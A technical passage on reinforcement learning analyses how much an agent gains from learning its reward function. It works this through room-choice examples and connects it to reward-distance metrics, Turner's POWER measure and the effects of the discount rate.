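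Learning the reward function can have value even when a state looks bad on average. Suppose that room A always gives a reward of 1, while room D gives −20 with probability 0.99 and 3 with probability 0.01. An uninformed robot would never go to D, because its average reward is −19.77. An informed robot would go there with probability 0.01 and gain 2 per step, so learning the reward function is worth 0.01 × 2 × 9 = 0.18. This value is zero only if D has no chance of giving more than 1.

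### Compromise options

Full agreement is rare, but the value can also be small when one policy does fairly well under every likely reward function. Room C was a compromise of this kind when it paid 0.6 per step. If it pays c under both R_A and R_B instead, with c between 0 and 1, the uninformed robot takes the best of three averages, so

value of reward information = γ/(1−γ) × (1 − max(p, 1−p, c)).

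At p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value of learning the reward function is 4.5 without room C. Adding room C with c = 0.9 lowers it to 0.9. Room C matters only if c is greater than both p and 1−p, that is, if the compromise has a higher expected reward than acting on the robot's best guess. At c = 1 the value is zero, because going to room C is then optimal under both reward functions.

A compromise reduces the value of learning the reward function more when there are more possible reward functions. Suppose there are ten rooms and ten equally likely reward functions, each of which gives a reward of 1 only in its own room. An agent that guesses gets 0.1 per step on average, and learning the correct reward function is worth 8.1. Adding a room that gives 0.9 under all ten reduces that value to 0.9, the same as with two reward functions.

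Suppose a policy has a regret of at most ε under reward functions with a total probability of 1−δ, and at most M under the rest. Its expected regret is then at most (1−δ)ε + δM, so the value of reward information is at most ε + δM. This bound can be small because the policy does well under all the reward functions (small ε, with δ at zero), or because the reward functions under which it does badly are very unlikely (small δ). Going to room C at c = 0.9 is an example of the first case, with ε = 0.9. Going to room A when the robot is 99% sure of R_A is an example of the second.

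### Planning for every set of weights

Multi-objective planning deals with a similar kind of uncertainty. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a public transport system whose planners want to cut both travel times and pollution. The planners can put a price on each, but the price of pollution credits changes constantly, and working out a new plan every day may take too long. They can instead compute a set of policies in advance that includes an optimal one for every possible price, and pick one once they know the price. When the total reward is a weighted sum of the objectives, the survey calls such a set a convex coverage set.

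Each choice of weights gives one reward function, so uncertainty about the weights is a prior over reward functions. The mean reward function is the one with the average weights, so planners who must commit before seeing the price should plan for the average price. If one policy is optimal for every set of weights, knowing the weights has no value under any prior.

But a larger set doesn't necessarily make the weights more valuable to know. Suppose room A serves one objective and room B the other, with weights w and 1−w, and w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Room C serves both objectives at level c, so its reward is c whatever the weights. If c is at least 0.5, a robot that knows w goes to C when w lies between 1−c and c, and otherwise goes to the room with the larger weight. It averages c(2c−1) + (1−c²) = 1 − c + c² per step. A robot that doesn't know w goes to C and gets c,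 so knowing the weights adds (1−c)² per step. The totals at γ = 0.9 are as follows.

| Rooms available | Rooms optimal for some weights | Informed robot | Uninformed robot | Value of knowing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| A, B, and C paying 0.6 | 3 | 6.84 | 5.4 | 1.44 |
| A, B, and C paying 0.9 | 3 | 8.19 | 8.1 | 0.09 |

The coverage set grows from two rooms to three, but the value of learning the reward function falls. That value depends on how far the best single policy falls short of the best policy for each set of weights, averaged over the prior.

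Planners have a good reason to compute the whole coverage set, even if they believe only a few sets of weights are possible. If w can only be 0 or 1, room C is never the best choice for a robot that knows w. A planner who kept only the policies that are optimal for one of those two values would discard the compromise, room C. The full coverage set includes it because it is optimal for an average of the two values.

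### How close two reward functions have to be

If all the likely reward functions are close to their mean, learning which one is right shouldn't be worth much, though how much it could be worth depends on how we define "close".

The most direct measure of how much two reward functions differ is the largest difference between their rewards. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its model of the world, gives a one-step example in which every reward in the model is wrong by β and the agent loses 2β. The true rewards for two actions are 2β and 0, but the model gives both a reward of β, and the agent breaks the tie by choosing the action whose true reward is 0.

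For the value of reward information, the factor of 2 disappears. Suppose every reward function in the prior differs from the mean by at most β in each state. The value is at most E[f_R·D], as the derivation of the tighter bound showed, where D = R − R̄ and f_R is the visit distribution of an optimal policy for R. The first visit to the start state contributes D(s₀), which averages zero over the prior. The remaining visits add up to γ/(1−γ) and contribute at most β each, so

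value of reward information ≤ βγ/(1−γ).

The two-room world at p = 0.5 reaches this bound, since β = 0.5 and the value is 0.5 × 9. In the *Dual-Frontier* example, if the mean reward is β for both actions, the opposite error must be just as likely, assuming these are the only two possibilities. The agent then loses 2β only half the time. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, an answer is worth at most 0.09.

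However, the size of the difference between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they favour the same policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that R and a large positive multiple of R can be any distance apart while ranking all policies in the same order. If R is scaled down far enough, it can also be as close as we like to its own negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. The bound above still holds in that case because there is very little reward to gain or lose, but an agent that optimised the wrong function would choose the worst policy instead of the best.

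Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. It first removes shaping and then measures the correlation between the two reward functions over some chosen distribution of moves, which gives a distance between 0 and 1. They prove that an agent which follows the optimal policy for R₂ when R₁ is right has a regret of at most

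16K‖R₁‖ × EPIC distance / (1−γ),

where ‖R₁‖ is the size of R₁. K measures how well the chosen distribution covers the moves that the two optimal policies make. With a uniform distribution, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 18 in the two-room world. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is then 16 × 18 × 10 = 2,880, before counting the size of R₁. No policy in that world can lose more than 9, so the distance has to be well below 0.01 before the bound is any use.

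Skalse and colleagues care less about the constant than about the comparison with ‖R₁‖. A reward function can have very large rewards and still leave the agent little to gain or lose, for instance if the rewards are nearly the same everywhere it can go. Their own distances, STARC metrics, use the known environment and bound regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, the same scale as Turner's proportional regret. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. DARD is an earlier distance that also uses the environment but was published without a regret bound.

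The STARC theorem gives a bound for a clustered prior in one step. Take R as the true reward function and R̄ as the one the agent plans for. For some constant U that depends on the environment and the metric, the regret of π̄ under R is at most U times the gap between the best and worst values under R, times the distance d(R, R̄). Averaging over the prior,

value of reward information ≤ U × E[(V*(R) − V_min(R)) × d(R, R̄)].

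If the distances between the likely reward functions are small enough, learning which one is correct is worth only a small part of the value at stake. This bound is much less useful for a broad prior. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that two reward functions rank policies in nearly the same order when their distance is near 0 and in nearly the opposite order when it is near 1, and that almost all pairs have a distance close to 0.5.

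A large distance between two reward functions also doesn't show that learning which one is correct is valuable. Skalse and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret, but it concerns the worst pair of policies that the two reward functions rank differently, and that pair need not include an optimal policy. The two reward functions that agree on room X and disagree about Y and Z are some distance apart, but learning which one is correct has no value.

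These distances were designed to test learned reward functions. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them when the true rewards are available for comparison. An agent with only a prior can instead measure distances from the prior's mean, but this takes a lot of computation in large environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing exact value functions becomes impractical there, so methods that need them have to rely on neural network estimates.

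### Small according to a wrong prior

All of this assumes that the prior is reasonable. Suppose there is no room C and the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to R_A. At γ = 0.9, the value of reward information is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so the robot should not give up even 0.1 in reward for an answer. If R_B is right, the robot loses 9, which is 100 times the value it calculated for the information.

The robot's reasoning is sound if it is right 99 times in 100. But if robots with this prior are wrong 20 times in 100, an answer gains them 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on average, twenty times what they would calculate. If the prior leaves out R_B, the calculated value is zero. The calculation can't reveal the mistake because it uses the mistaken probabilities, so an assistant this sure of what its user wants would see little reason to ask.

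One remedy is to use a broader prior. For example, the robot could give 90% weight to the original prior and 10% to an even split between R_A and R_B. The probability of R_A then falls to 0.941, and the value rises to 0.059 × 9 = 0.531.

In general, the value of reward information is concave in the prior, because the informed agent's average is linear in the probabilities and V*(R̄) is convex in them. Mixing in a share ε of a broad prior therefore gives a value of at least ε times the broad prior's own value, which here is 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45. But if the original prior was right, the robot will accept a loss of up to 0.531 to get answers worth 0.09. The broad prior also has to include the true reward function, or something close to it, which is hard to ensure when the designers haven't thought of it.

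The other remedy is to drop the probabilities and minimise the worst-case regret, as Regan and Boutilier do in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Savage suggested this criterion but didn't endorse it. If the chosen policy has a worst-case regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward function in the set. But it can do much worse on average than a policy chosen using the probabilities. With only rooms A and B, minimising worst-case regret means tossing a coin, which has an expected loss of 4.5. Under the robot's 99% prior, going to room A has an expected loss of only 0.09.

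Caution sacrifices much less expected reward when there is a good compromise. If room C gives a reward of 0.9 under both reward functions, going there limits the loss to 0.9 under either one. (Turner's theorem that the worst case is at least half the range doesn't apply, because R_B is no longer the reverse of R_A when both give 0.9 in room C.) A robot that trusts its 99% prior still goes to room A, where its expected reward is 8.91 instead of 8.1. By choosing room C, it would give up 0.81 on average to avoid a possible loss of 9, and it would get more reward on average if its real chance of being right about R_A were below 90%.

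## When the environment leaves the agent little to choose

Knowing the reward function doesn't help an agent that can't act on that knowledge. Suppose someone locks room B, so that both of the robot's actions lead to room A. Room A may give a reward of 1 per step or 0, so the robot's return could be 9 or 0, but knowing which wouldn't change the return. Turner remarks that an agent with only one visit distribution makes no meaningful choices. For such an agent, every policy is optimal for every reward function, so the value of reward information is zero under any prior.

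If the visit distributions differ only a little, the value of reward information is small but not zero. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, this value is at most the largest total-variation distance between any two visit distributions, whatever the agent believes. This follows from the earlier argument about moved visits.

When only two visit distributions are possible, the value of learning the reward function is at most half the distance between them. An uninformed agent does at least as well as one that picks between the two by tossing a fair coin, and the coin-tosser's visit distribution is half that distance from each. So in the two-room world, the value is at most 4.5 for any prior over rewards between 0 and 1, and an even split between R_A and R_B reaches that maximum.

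### POWER

The distance is 9 whether there are two permanent rooms or a hundred, so it can't show how the number of options matters, but POWER can. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced POWER as a definition of control, in order to prove that most goals give an agent a reason to gain control over its environment.

They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they start from the optimal value of a state, averaged over the prior. They then make two changes. The agent collects the reward of its current state whatever it does, so they subtract that reward. The average also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so they rescale it:

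POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(R) − R(s)].

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the same two reasons for the changes. The discounted visits after the current step add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes POWER an average reward per step. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes POWER as the average normalised optimal value without the current step.

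At the start of the two-room world, POWER is 1 if the robot is unsure whether R_A or R_B is the right reward function, because a robot that knows which is right earns 1 at every later step. Inside room A, POWER is p, the probability that R_A is right.

The link to the value of reward information takes three lines to derive. Rearranging the definition gives

E[V*(R)] = R̄(s) + γ/(1−γ) × POWER(s).

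The same equation holds for a prior that is certain of the mean reward function:

V*(R̄) = R̄(s) + γ/(1−γ) × POWER_R̄(s),

where POWER_R̄ is the POWER that the state would have under that prior. Subtracting the second line from the first,

value of reward information = γ/(1−γ) × (POWER(s) − POWER_R̄(s)).

In the two-room world with p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this is 9 × (1 − 0.5) = 4.5, as before.

The identity also lets us estimate the value when the prior contains too many reward functions to list. To estimate POWER, we draw reward functions from the prior, solve the planning problem for each and average the results. Turner proves that this estimate quickly becomes accurate as the number of draws grows. With rewards between 0 and 1, about 18,400 draws are enough to get within 0.01 of the true POWER with 95% confidence. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the environment,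 although the work of solving each problem does. Solving one more planning problem, for the mean reward function, gives the second term.

### When every state looks the same beforehand

The second term is simplest when the prior draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, as in Turner's uniform example. Write X for the reward of a single state. The mean reward function then pays E[X] everywhere, so POWER_R̄ is E[X] and

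value of reward information = γ/(1−γ) × (POWER(s) − E[X]).

Under such a prior, an uninformed agent has no reason to prefer one policy over another. Anything an informed agent earns above E[X] per step comes from being able to choose.

Turner's Lemma F.186 shows that POWER is never below E[X]. If X has a continuous distribution and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, the two are equal exactly when the agent has only one visit distribution. So for these priors, learning the reward function has no value if and only if the agent has no choice.

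This result holds for any X that isn't constant, whether or not its distribution is continuous. Any two different visit distributions f and f′ have entries with the same sum, and every state has the same mean reward, so the difference in their values, (f′ − f)·R, has mean zero. Because the rewards are independent, the variance of this difference is the variance of X times the sum of the squared entries of f′ − f, which is positive. Each visit distribution is therefore better than the other with positive probability, and an agent gains by knowing which is better. Without independence, the result can fail. For example, if one coin toss decides whether both rooms give a reward of 1 or both give 0, learning the rewards is worth nothing.

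By Lemma F.188, POWER is at most the expected maximum of |S| draws from X, where |S| is the number of states. Under the same conditions on X and γ, the agent reaches this bound only if it can move to any state in one step with certainty and then stay there. The two-room world falls short of the bound because the robot can't stay in the start state. If it could, and the start state's reward came from the same distribution, it could choose among three places to settle instead of two.

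### How much each extra room adds

Suppose the robot has n permanent rooms to choose from, each with an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected maximum of n such draws is n/(n+1), so at γ = 0.9 learning the reward function is worth 9 × (n/(n+1) − 1/2).

| Rooms | Expected reward of the best room | Value of reward information | Added by the last room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
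| 2 | 0.667 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 3.68 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 4.41 | 0.001 |

The value of learning the reward function stays below 4.5 for any number of rooms, because no room gives a reward above 1 and an uninformed robot already averages 1/2.

An extra room helps only if it turns out to be the best one. With n rooms already there, the new one is the best with probability 1/(n+1), and it then beats the runner-up by 1/(n+2) on average. The expected gain per step is the product of the two. Both factors shrink as n grows, so each new room adds less than the one before. The third room adds 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 per step, or 0.75 over 9 steps.

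The gains from adding rooms shrink for any distribution of rewards, but they can shrink much more slowly. Suppose each room pays 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. With two rooms, learning the reward function is worth only 0.09, because probably neither room pays. With ten rooms it is worth 0.77, and with a hundred it is worth 5.6. The second room adds 0.089, and the hundredth still adds 0.033. When good outcomes are rare, an agent needs many options before learning the reward function is worth much.

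An option also adds less to the value of learning the reward function if the agent can't stay with it. In the running example of Turner and colleagues, with uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 in a dead end. Where the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave immediately, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), or 0.588 at γ = 0.9. Where it can stay in either of two neighbouring states, POWER is 2/3. By the identity, at γ = 0.9, learning the reward function is worth 0 in the dead end, 0.79 where the agent must leave the neighbouring state and 1.5 where it can stay in either state.

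### Forced moves before the first choice

Now suppose that the robot has to walk down a corridor before it reaches the doors. The corridor starts at s₀ and takes ℓ moves, during which the robot has no choice, and the doors are at s_ℓ. Writing V*(R; s) for the optimal value from state s,

V*(R; s₀) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ^(ℓ−1)R(s_(ℓ−1)) + γ^ℓ V*(R; s_ℓ).

The same equation holds with R̄ in place of R. If we average the first equation over the prior and subtract the second, the rewards in the corridor cancel, which leaves

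value at s₀ = γ^ℓ × value at s_ℓ.

This derivation works for any prior. For independent rewards, it agrees with Turner's result that POWER at the start of the corridor is (1−γ^ℓ)E[X] plus γ^ℓ times POWER at the end. (The formula in Turner's Corollary F.194 omits a factor of 1−γ from the corridor's rewards, but the remark below it has the right total.)

With two uniform rooms at γ = 0.9, a corridor of seven moves lowers the value of reward information from 1.5 to 0.72, and one of twenty moves lowers it to 0.18. The corridor only postpones the choice, so it lowers the value less for a patient agent. At γ = 0.99, seven moves lower it by about 7%.

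If the corridor's endpoint is random, the value of the answer is the average of its values at the possible endpoints, multiplied by γ^ℓ as before. For example, if the corridor is equally likely to end at the two doors or at a dead end, the answer is worth half as much as if the corridor always ended at the doors.

### Paths that merge again

An agent can also have a real choice whose effects don't last. Suppose that whichever room the robot chooses, it must leave after one step for the same hall, where it stays for good. Turner calculates the POWER of such a start state as (1−γ) times the expected maximum of two draws, plus γ times E[X]. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the value of reward information is 0.9 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 0.15, a tenth of what it would be if the robot stayed in its chosen room for good.

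If the paths stay apart for m steps before they merge, the robot's visits differ only at steps 1 to m. The distance between the two visit distributions is then

γ + γ² + … + γ^m,

which is less than m however patient the agent is. With rewards between 0 and 1, an answer can never be worth more than m, or more than m/2 if there are only two paths. A robot choosing between permanent rooms is in a very different position. With R_A and R_B equally likely, knowing which is right is worth 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99. If the rooms lead to the same hall after one step, it is worth 0.45 and 0.495.

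The paths can differ in length. Suppose one takes a steps and the other takes b, where b > a. The robot on the shorter path arrives early and spends more time in whatever comes next, but this affects only the visits for steps a+1 to b. The distance is therefore at most γ + … + γ^b, which is less than b. Turner uses similar arithmetic in Lemma F.94 to compare two starting points on the same path. If they are ℓ steps apart and the agent never turns back, the visit distributions differ by 1 + γ + … + γ^(ℓ−1), which is at most ℓ.

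These limits assume that the agent has no further choices after the paths merge. If it does have further choices, and both paths take m steps, the optimal value is the best return on the way to the meeting point plus γ^(m+1) times the optimal value from there. The values of information add up in the same way. Suppose the hall leads to two permanent rooms with independent uniform rewards. Learning the reward function at the start is then worth 0.15 for the first choice and 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.215 for the second, or 1.365 in all. About nine-tenths of this comes from the choice the robot makes after it reaches the hall.

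The value of learning the rewards also depends on whether the agent can switch paths along the way. Suppose the two paths are corridors of five rooms each, and each room's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution. At γ = 0.9, a robot that must pick a corridor at the start gains about 0.27 from learning all the rewards, because the good and bad rooms in each corridor tend to cancel out. A robot that can cross to the other corridor at every step gains 0.61, because it can always take the better of the next two rooms.

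The second figure follows from Turner's Proposition F.198, which applies to deterministic environments where no move restricts the agent's later ones, until perhaps it settles in a permanent state. Let N_t be the number of states that the agent can reach in exactly t steps. Substituting the proposition's formula for POWER into the identity gives

value of reward information = Σ_t γ^t × (expected maximum of N_t draws − E[X]).

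The sum starts at t = 1. Steps add nothing when forced moves or merged paths leave the agent only one possible state. In other environments the sum is an upper limit, since the agent can't do better at step t than the best state it can reach. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, the agent can find this limit just by counting the states it can reach at each step. But for the five-room corridors without crossings, the limit is more than twice the true value.

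### Choices that only sometimes take effect

Suppose that the robot's choice of room takes effect with probability λ. Otherwise the robot lands in a room that doesn't depend on its choice. Its visit distribution is then

f = λ f_choice + (1−λ) g,

where f_choice is what it would get with full control, and g is the same for every choice. Under any reward function, the second part adds (1−λ) g·R to the value of every policy. On average this adds the same amount for the informed and uninformed robots, so it cancels, and the value of reward information is λ times its value with full control.

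The faulty door from the two-room world is an example, provided the door to room B works. The robot gets the room it chose with probability 0.8 and otherwise lands in room B, whichever room it chose. If R_A and R_B are equally likely, this lowers the value of the answer from 4.5 to 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6. If the choice took effect with probability λ = 0.1, the value would be only 0.45.

This holds only if the agent has a single attempt. Suppose that a door jams nine times in ten, but a jam leaves the robot where it was, free to try again on the next step. The discounted number of steps it spends in the chosen room, W, satisfies

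W = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × W,

which gives W = 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74. The answer is then worth half of this, 2.37, or more than five times as much as with a single attempt. Unreliable actions make the reward function much less worth knowing when a failure is final, but when the agent can try again they mostly cause delay.

An agent can also lack control because it doesn't know what its actions do. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five terminal states and 10^(10^10) actions. Two of the terminal states are almost impossible to find because only one action leads to each. They compare three agents as γ approaches 1. The first knows nothing about the environment and acts at random, the second knows how to reach three of the terminal states, and the third knows how to reach all five.

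With uniform rewards, these agents average 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6 per step in the long run once they know the reward function, and 1/2 each if they don't. So learning the reward function is worth nothing to the first agent, 1/4 per step to the second and 1/3 to the third. The first agent needs to learn how its environment works before information about the goal can help it.

### High POWER with little to learn

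When every state has the same mean reward, POWER_R̄ is the same everywhere, so at a fixed discount rate, learning the reward function is worth most in the states with the most POWER. This is no longer true when the mean rewards differ, because a state can have high POWER just by being close to rewards the agent already expects to be good.

Turner calculates POWER for a state with three rooms. Two have rewards drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and the third has a reward distributed as the larger of two such draws. POWER is 4/5, compared with 3/4 when all three rooms are uniform, so an agent that knows the reward function is better off with this third room. But an agent that doesn't know the reward function will go straight to the third room, where the average reward is 2/3. Learning the reward function is therefore worth 9 × (4/5 − 2/3) = 1.2 at γ = 0.9, compared with 2.25 when all three rooms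 are uniform.

Adding a constant to every reward has a similar effect. It raises POWER by the same constant, by Turner's Proposition F.260, but leaves the value of reward information unchanged. In the extreme case, Turner and colleagues consider a prior under which it is certain that only a terminal state gives any reward. That state then has the highest possible POWER, although an agent there has no options and nothing to learn.

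POWER can even stay the same while the value of reward information rises from zero to its maximum. Proposition F.253 of Turner's thesis shows that the POWER of a mixture of two priors is the weighted average of their POWERs. At the start of the two-room world, POWER is 1 whether the robot is certain of R_A or certain of R_B, so it is 1 for every mixture of the two. The value of reward information is zero in both certain cases and 4.5 for an even mixture. The whole difference comes from POWER_R̄, which falls from 1 to 0.5 because a robot that can't tell the rooms apart expects to get half as much reward.

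## How the discount rate changes the value

In the identity relating the value of reward information to POWER, the discount rate γ sets the factor γ/(1−γ) and also affects both POWER terms. As γ rises and the agent becomes more patient, the factor always grows, but the gap between the POWER terms may grow, shrink or disappear. Whether a more patient agent gains more from learning about the reward function therefore depends on the environment and on what the agent is unsure about.

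### Total value and value per step

A patient agent gives weight to more steps, so most of its totals are larger. The normalised value corrects for this by multiplying the total by 1−γ, which turns it into an amount per step. Multiplying both sides of the POWER identity by 1−γ gives

normalised value of reward information = γ × (POWER(s) − POWER_R̄(s)).

The table shows both quantities for the two-room world when R_A and R_B are equally likely. The second column is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), a rough measure of how many steps matter to the agent. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) use it to choose discount rates for their experiments in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, roughly doubling the horizon from each rate to the next.

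| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Informed robot's return | Value of reward information | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.5 | 0.495 |

Between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the total value of learning the reward function grows 99-fold, while the normalised value only doubles. If the agent gives up reward once, before acting, to learn the reward function, it should compare that loss with the total value. If it instead gives up c at every step from the start, the discounted losses add up to c/(1−γ), so it should compare c with the normalised value.

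An answer can have a large total value but a small normalised (per-step) value. If the two rooms last for 1,000 steps and then both lead to the same hall, then at γ = 0.9999 knowing which room gives reward is worth about 476 in total but only 0.048 per step. The total can't be small when the normalised value is large, because the total is never smaller than the normalised value.

At γ = 0.1, the answer is worth only 0.056, but that is half of what the informed robot earns, so absolute values alone don't measure how much the answer matters.

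### Very impatient agents

At γ = 0, only the first reward counts. If reward depends only on the current state, the agent receives R(s) in the start state s whatever it does next, so every policy is optimal, as Turner notes. Both terms of the definition equal R̄(s), so the value of reward information is zero.

To see how the value grows from there, divide the POWER identity by γ:

value / γ = (POWER(s) − POWER_R̄(s)) / (1−γ).

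Write r(a) for the expected reward of the next state after action a. By Turner's Lemma F.185, POWER tends to E[max_a r(a)] as γ goes to 0. Applying the same lemma to a prior that is certain of the mean reward function gives max_a E[r(a)] for the second term. So

value / γ → E[max_a r(a)] − max_a E[r(a)].

The right-hand side is the value of perfect information about a single choice whose payoff is the next state's reward. For small γ, the value of reward information is therefore about γ times this one-step value. In the two-room world the one-step value is 0.5, so the estimate at γ = 0.1 is 0.05, compared with a true value of 0.056.

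If the gap is zero, the value shrinks faster than γ does. The gap is zero when one action gives the best next reward under every likely reward function, or when the agent has no choice on its first move.

### Rewards for actions

The value is zero at γ = 0 only because the first reward does not depend on the agent's action. Many papers, including *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023), instead assign rewards to state-action pairs, so the agent's action affects even the first reward.

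To compare the two conventions, let the robot receive a room's reward when it chooses to go there, instead of one step later when it is inside. Every payment after the first state's reward moves one step earlier. If V_π is a policy's value with rewards on states and V′_π is its value with rewards on actions, then

V_π = R(s) + γV′_π.

The start state's reward averages R̄(s) for the informed and uninformed agents alike, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. That leaves

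value with rewards on actions = (value with rewards on states) / γ.

In the two-room world, the answer is worth 0.5/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 5 instead of 4.5, a small difference. At γ = 0.1 it is 0.556 instead of 0.056, ten times as much, and at γ = 0 it is 0.5 instead of 0.

Rewards can be attached to states or to actions. Both conventions are legitimate, and they differ only in whether the agent can first influence its reward one step from now or immediately. An agent that cares only about the present has no use for the reward function if rewards are attached to states, but if they are attached to actions, it can use the function to choose its current action.

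### Very patient agents

As γ approaches 1, the total value usually grows without limit, so the normalised value is more useful to track. Multiplying a policy's visit distribution by 1−γ makes its entries sum to 1. As γ approaches 1, this normalised distribution approaches the share of time the policy spends in each state in the long run, which Turner calls a recurrent state distribution. If a robot goes to room A and stays there, it spends 100% of its time there in the long run, because the single step in the start state doesn't affect the long-run share. A robot that alternates forever between two connected rooms spends half its time in each.

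The limit of the normalised value follows from the definition. For any γ below 1,

normalised value = E[max_f (1−γ)f·R] − max_f (1−γ)f·R̄.

There are finitely many policies, and each one's (1−γ)f approaches its long-run behaviour d. Each maximum therefore approaches the maximum over the long-run behaviours. Because the rewards have fixed bounds, the average over the prior approaches its limit too, as in Turner's proof of the matching result for POWER (Lemma D.56). So as γ → 1,

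normalised value → E[max_d d·R] − max_d d·R̄.

This limit is the average of the best long-run rewards under each reward function, minus the best long-run reward for the mean reward function. In the two-room world at p = 0.5, it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With the faulty door to room A, a robot that knows the reward function averages 0.8 per step under R_A and 1 under R_B, or 0.9 overall, so the limit falls to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

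The limit is zero exactly when one long-run behaviour is best for almost every reward function in the prior. The proof is the same as for a fixed discount rate, with long-run behaviours in place of policies.

If the normalised value of reward information has a positive limit L as γ approaches 1, the total value grows without bound, roughly like L/(1−γ). If the limit is zero, the total stays bounded. The bound follows from Turner's Lemma D.45, which limits how fast any policy's normalised value can change with γ in a given environment. Taking maxima and averages preserves such a limit on the rate of change, so the normalised value of reward information also changes at a rate of at most some constant C. If it approaches zero as γ approaches 1, it is therefore at most C(1−γ) for any γ below 1, and dividing by 1−γ shows that the total is at most C.

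A bounded total can still be large. In the example where the rooms last for 1,000 steps, the limit is zero because both paths end in the same hall, yet the answer is worth almost 500 to a very patient robot. As Grand-Clément and Petrik point out, average reward ignores anything an agent gathers in a finite time, so an agent that judges an answer only by its long-run average would assign this one no value.

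Turner proves that in a communicating environment, where every state can be reached from every other, all states have the same POWER at γ = 1. This applies to both POWER terms, so as γ approaches 1, the normalised value of reward information tends to the same number from every state. That number need not be small. For example, it stays at 0.5 when a corridor connects rooms A and B, because a robot that never learns which room gives reward has no reason to use the corridor.

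### Three effects of patience

As the agent becomes more patient, the value of reward information can increase, increase and then decrease, or disappear. Three small changes to the two-room world produce these effects. In each case, the agent considers two reward functions equally likely.

Adding a corridor of 20 forced moves before the permanent rooms multiplies the value by γ^20, so at γ = 0.9 the value falls from 4.5 to about 0.55. The corridor also makes the value more sensitive to γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the value by 74 with the corridor, compared with 11 without it.

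If we remove the corridor and let both rooms lead to the same hall after one step, the total value is γ/2 and the normalised value is γ(1−γ)/2. The normalised value peaks at 0.125 when γ = 0.5. It is small when γ is near 0 because the robot heavily discounts a reward one step away, and small when γ is near 1 because one step is a tiny part of the robot's future.

Finally, let the robot choose between a one-step prize and a permanent room. The permanent room pays 0.6 per step under both reward functions. The prize pays 1 under one of them and 0 under the other, and the robot gets nothing after that. Going for the prize earns γ if the prize is there, while the permanent room earns 0.6γ/(1−γ). The prize is the better choice only if

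1 > 0.6/(1−γ), that is, γ < 0.4.

A robot that doesn't know whether the prize is there expects only 0.5γ from it, so it always takes the permanent room. For γ below 0.4, an informed robot does better half the time, and

value of reward information = 0.5 × (γ − 0.6γ/(1−γ)).

The value of learning the reward function peaks at about 0.025 near γ = 0.23 and reaches zero at γ = 0.4. Above that, the robot is still just as unsure about the prize, but it takes the permanent room whatever it hears.

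In the table, the normalised value follows the total in brackets.

| Environment | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 forced moves, then permanent rooms | about 0 | about 0 | 0.55 (0.055) | 40.5 (0.405) |
| Rooms that last one step and then merge | 0.05 (0.045) | 0.25 (0.125) | 0.45 (0.045) | 0.495 (0.005) |
| One-step prize or a permanent room | 0.017 (0.015) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

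### How a change of policy changes the value

The one-step prize loses its importance because the best policy for one of the reward functions changes at γ = 0.4. Turner's Lemma F.98 describes such changes in general. For a fixed reward function, each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are equal at only finitely many points unless they are equal everywhere, so the optimal policy can change only finitely many times as γ rises. Between changes, the optimal value follows a single formula. Turner shows that any two visit distributions can switch order at most 2|S| − 1 times, where |S| is the number of states. The limit is seven in the four-state prize example, where only one switch occurs.

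The value of reward information is the difference between the average optimal value for the likely reward functions and the optimal value for their mean. It can have a kink at any discount rate where the best policy changes for one of those functions or for the mean. It doesn't jump there, because the old and new policies earn the same at that rate.

Two examples from Samiei and colleagues show how much the results can vary. In both, an agent chooses between two branches, with rewards on actions. In the first, the left branch pays 10 immediately, and the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. When γ is lower, the agent discounts the 50 too heavily to wait for it, and when γ is higher, the later loss cancels too much of the gain.

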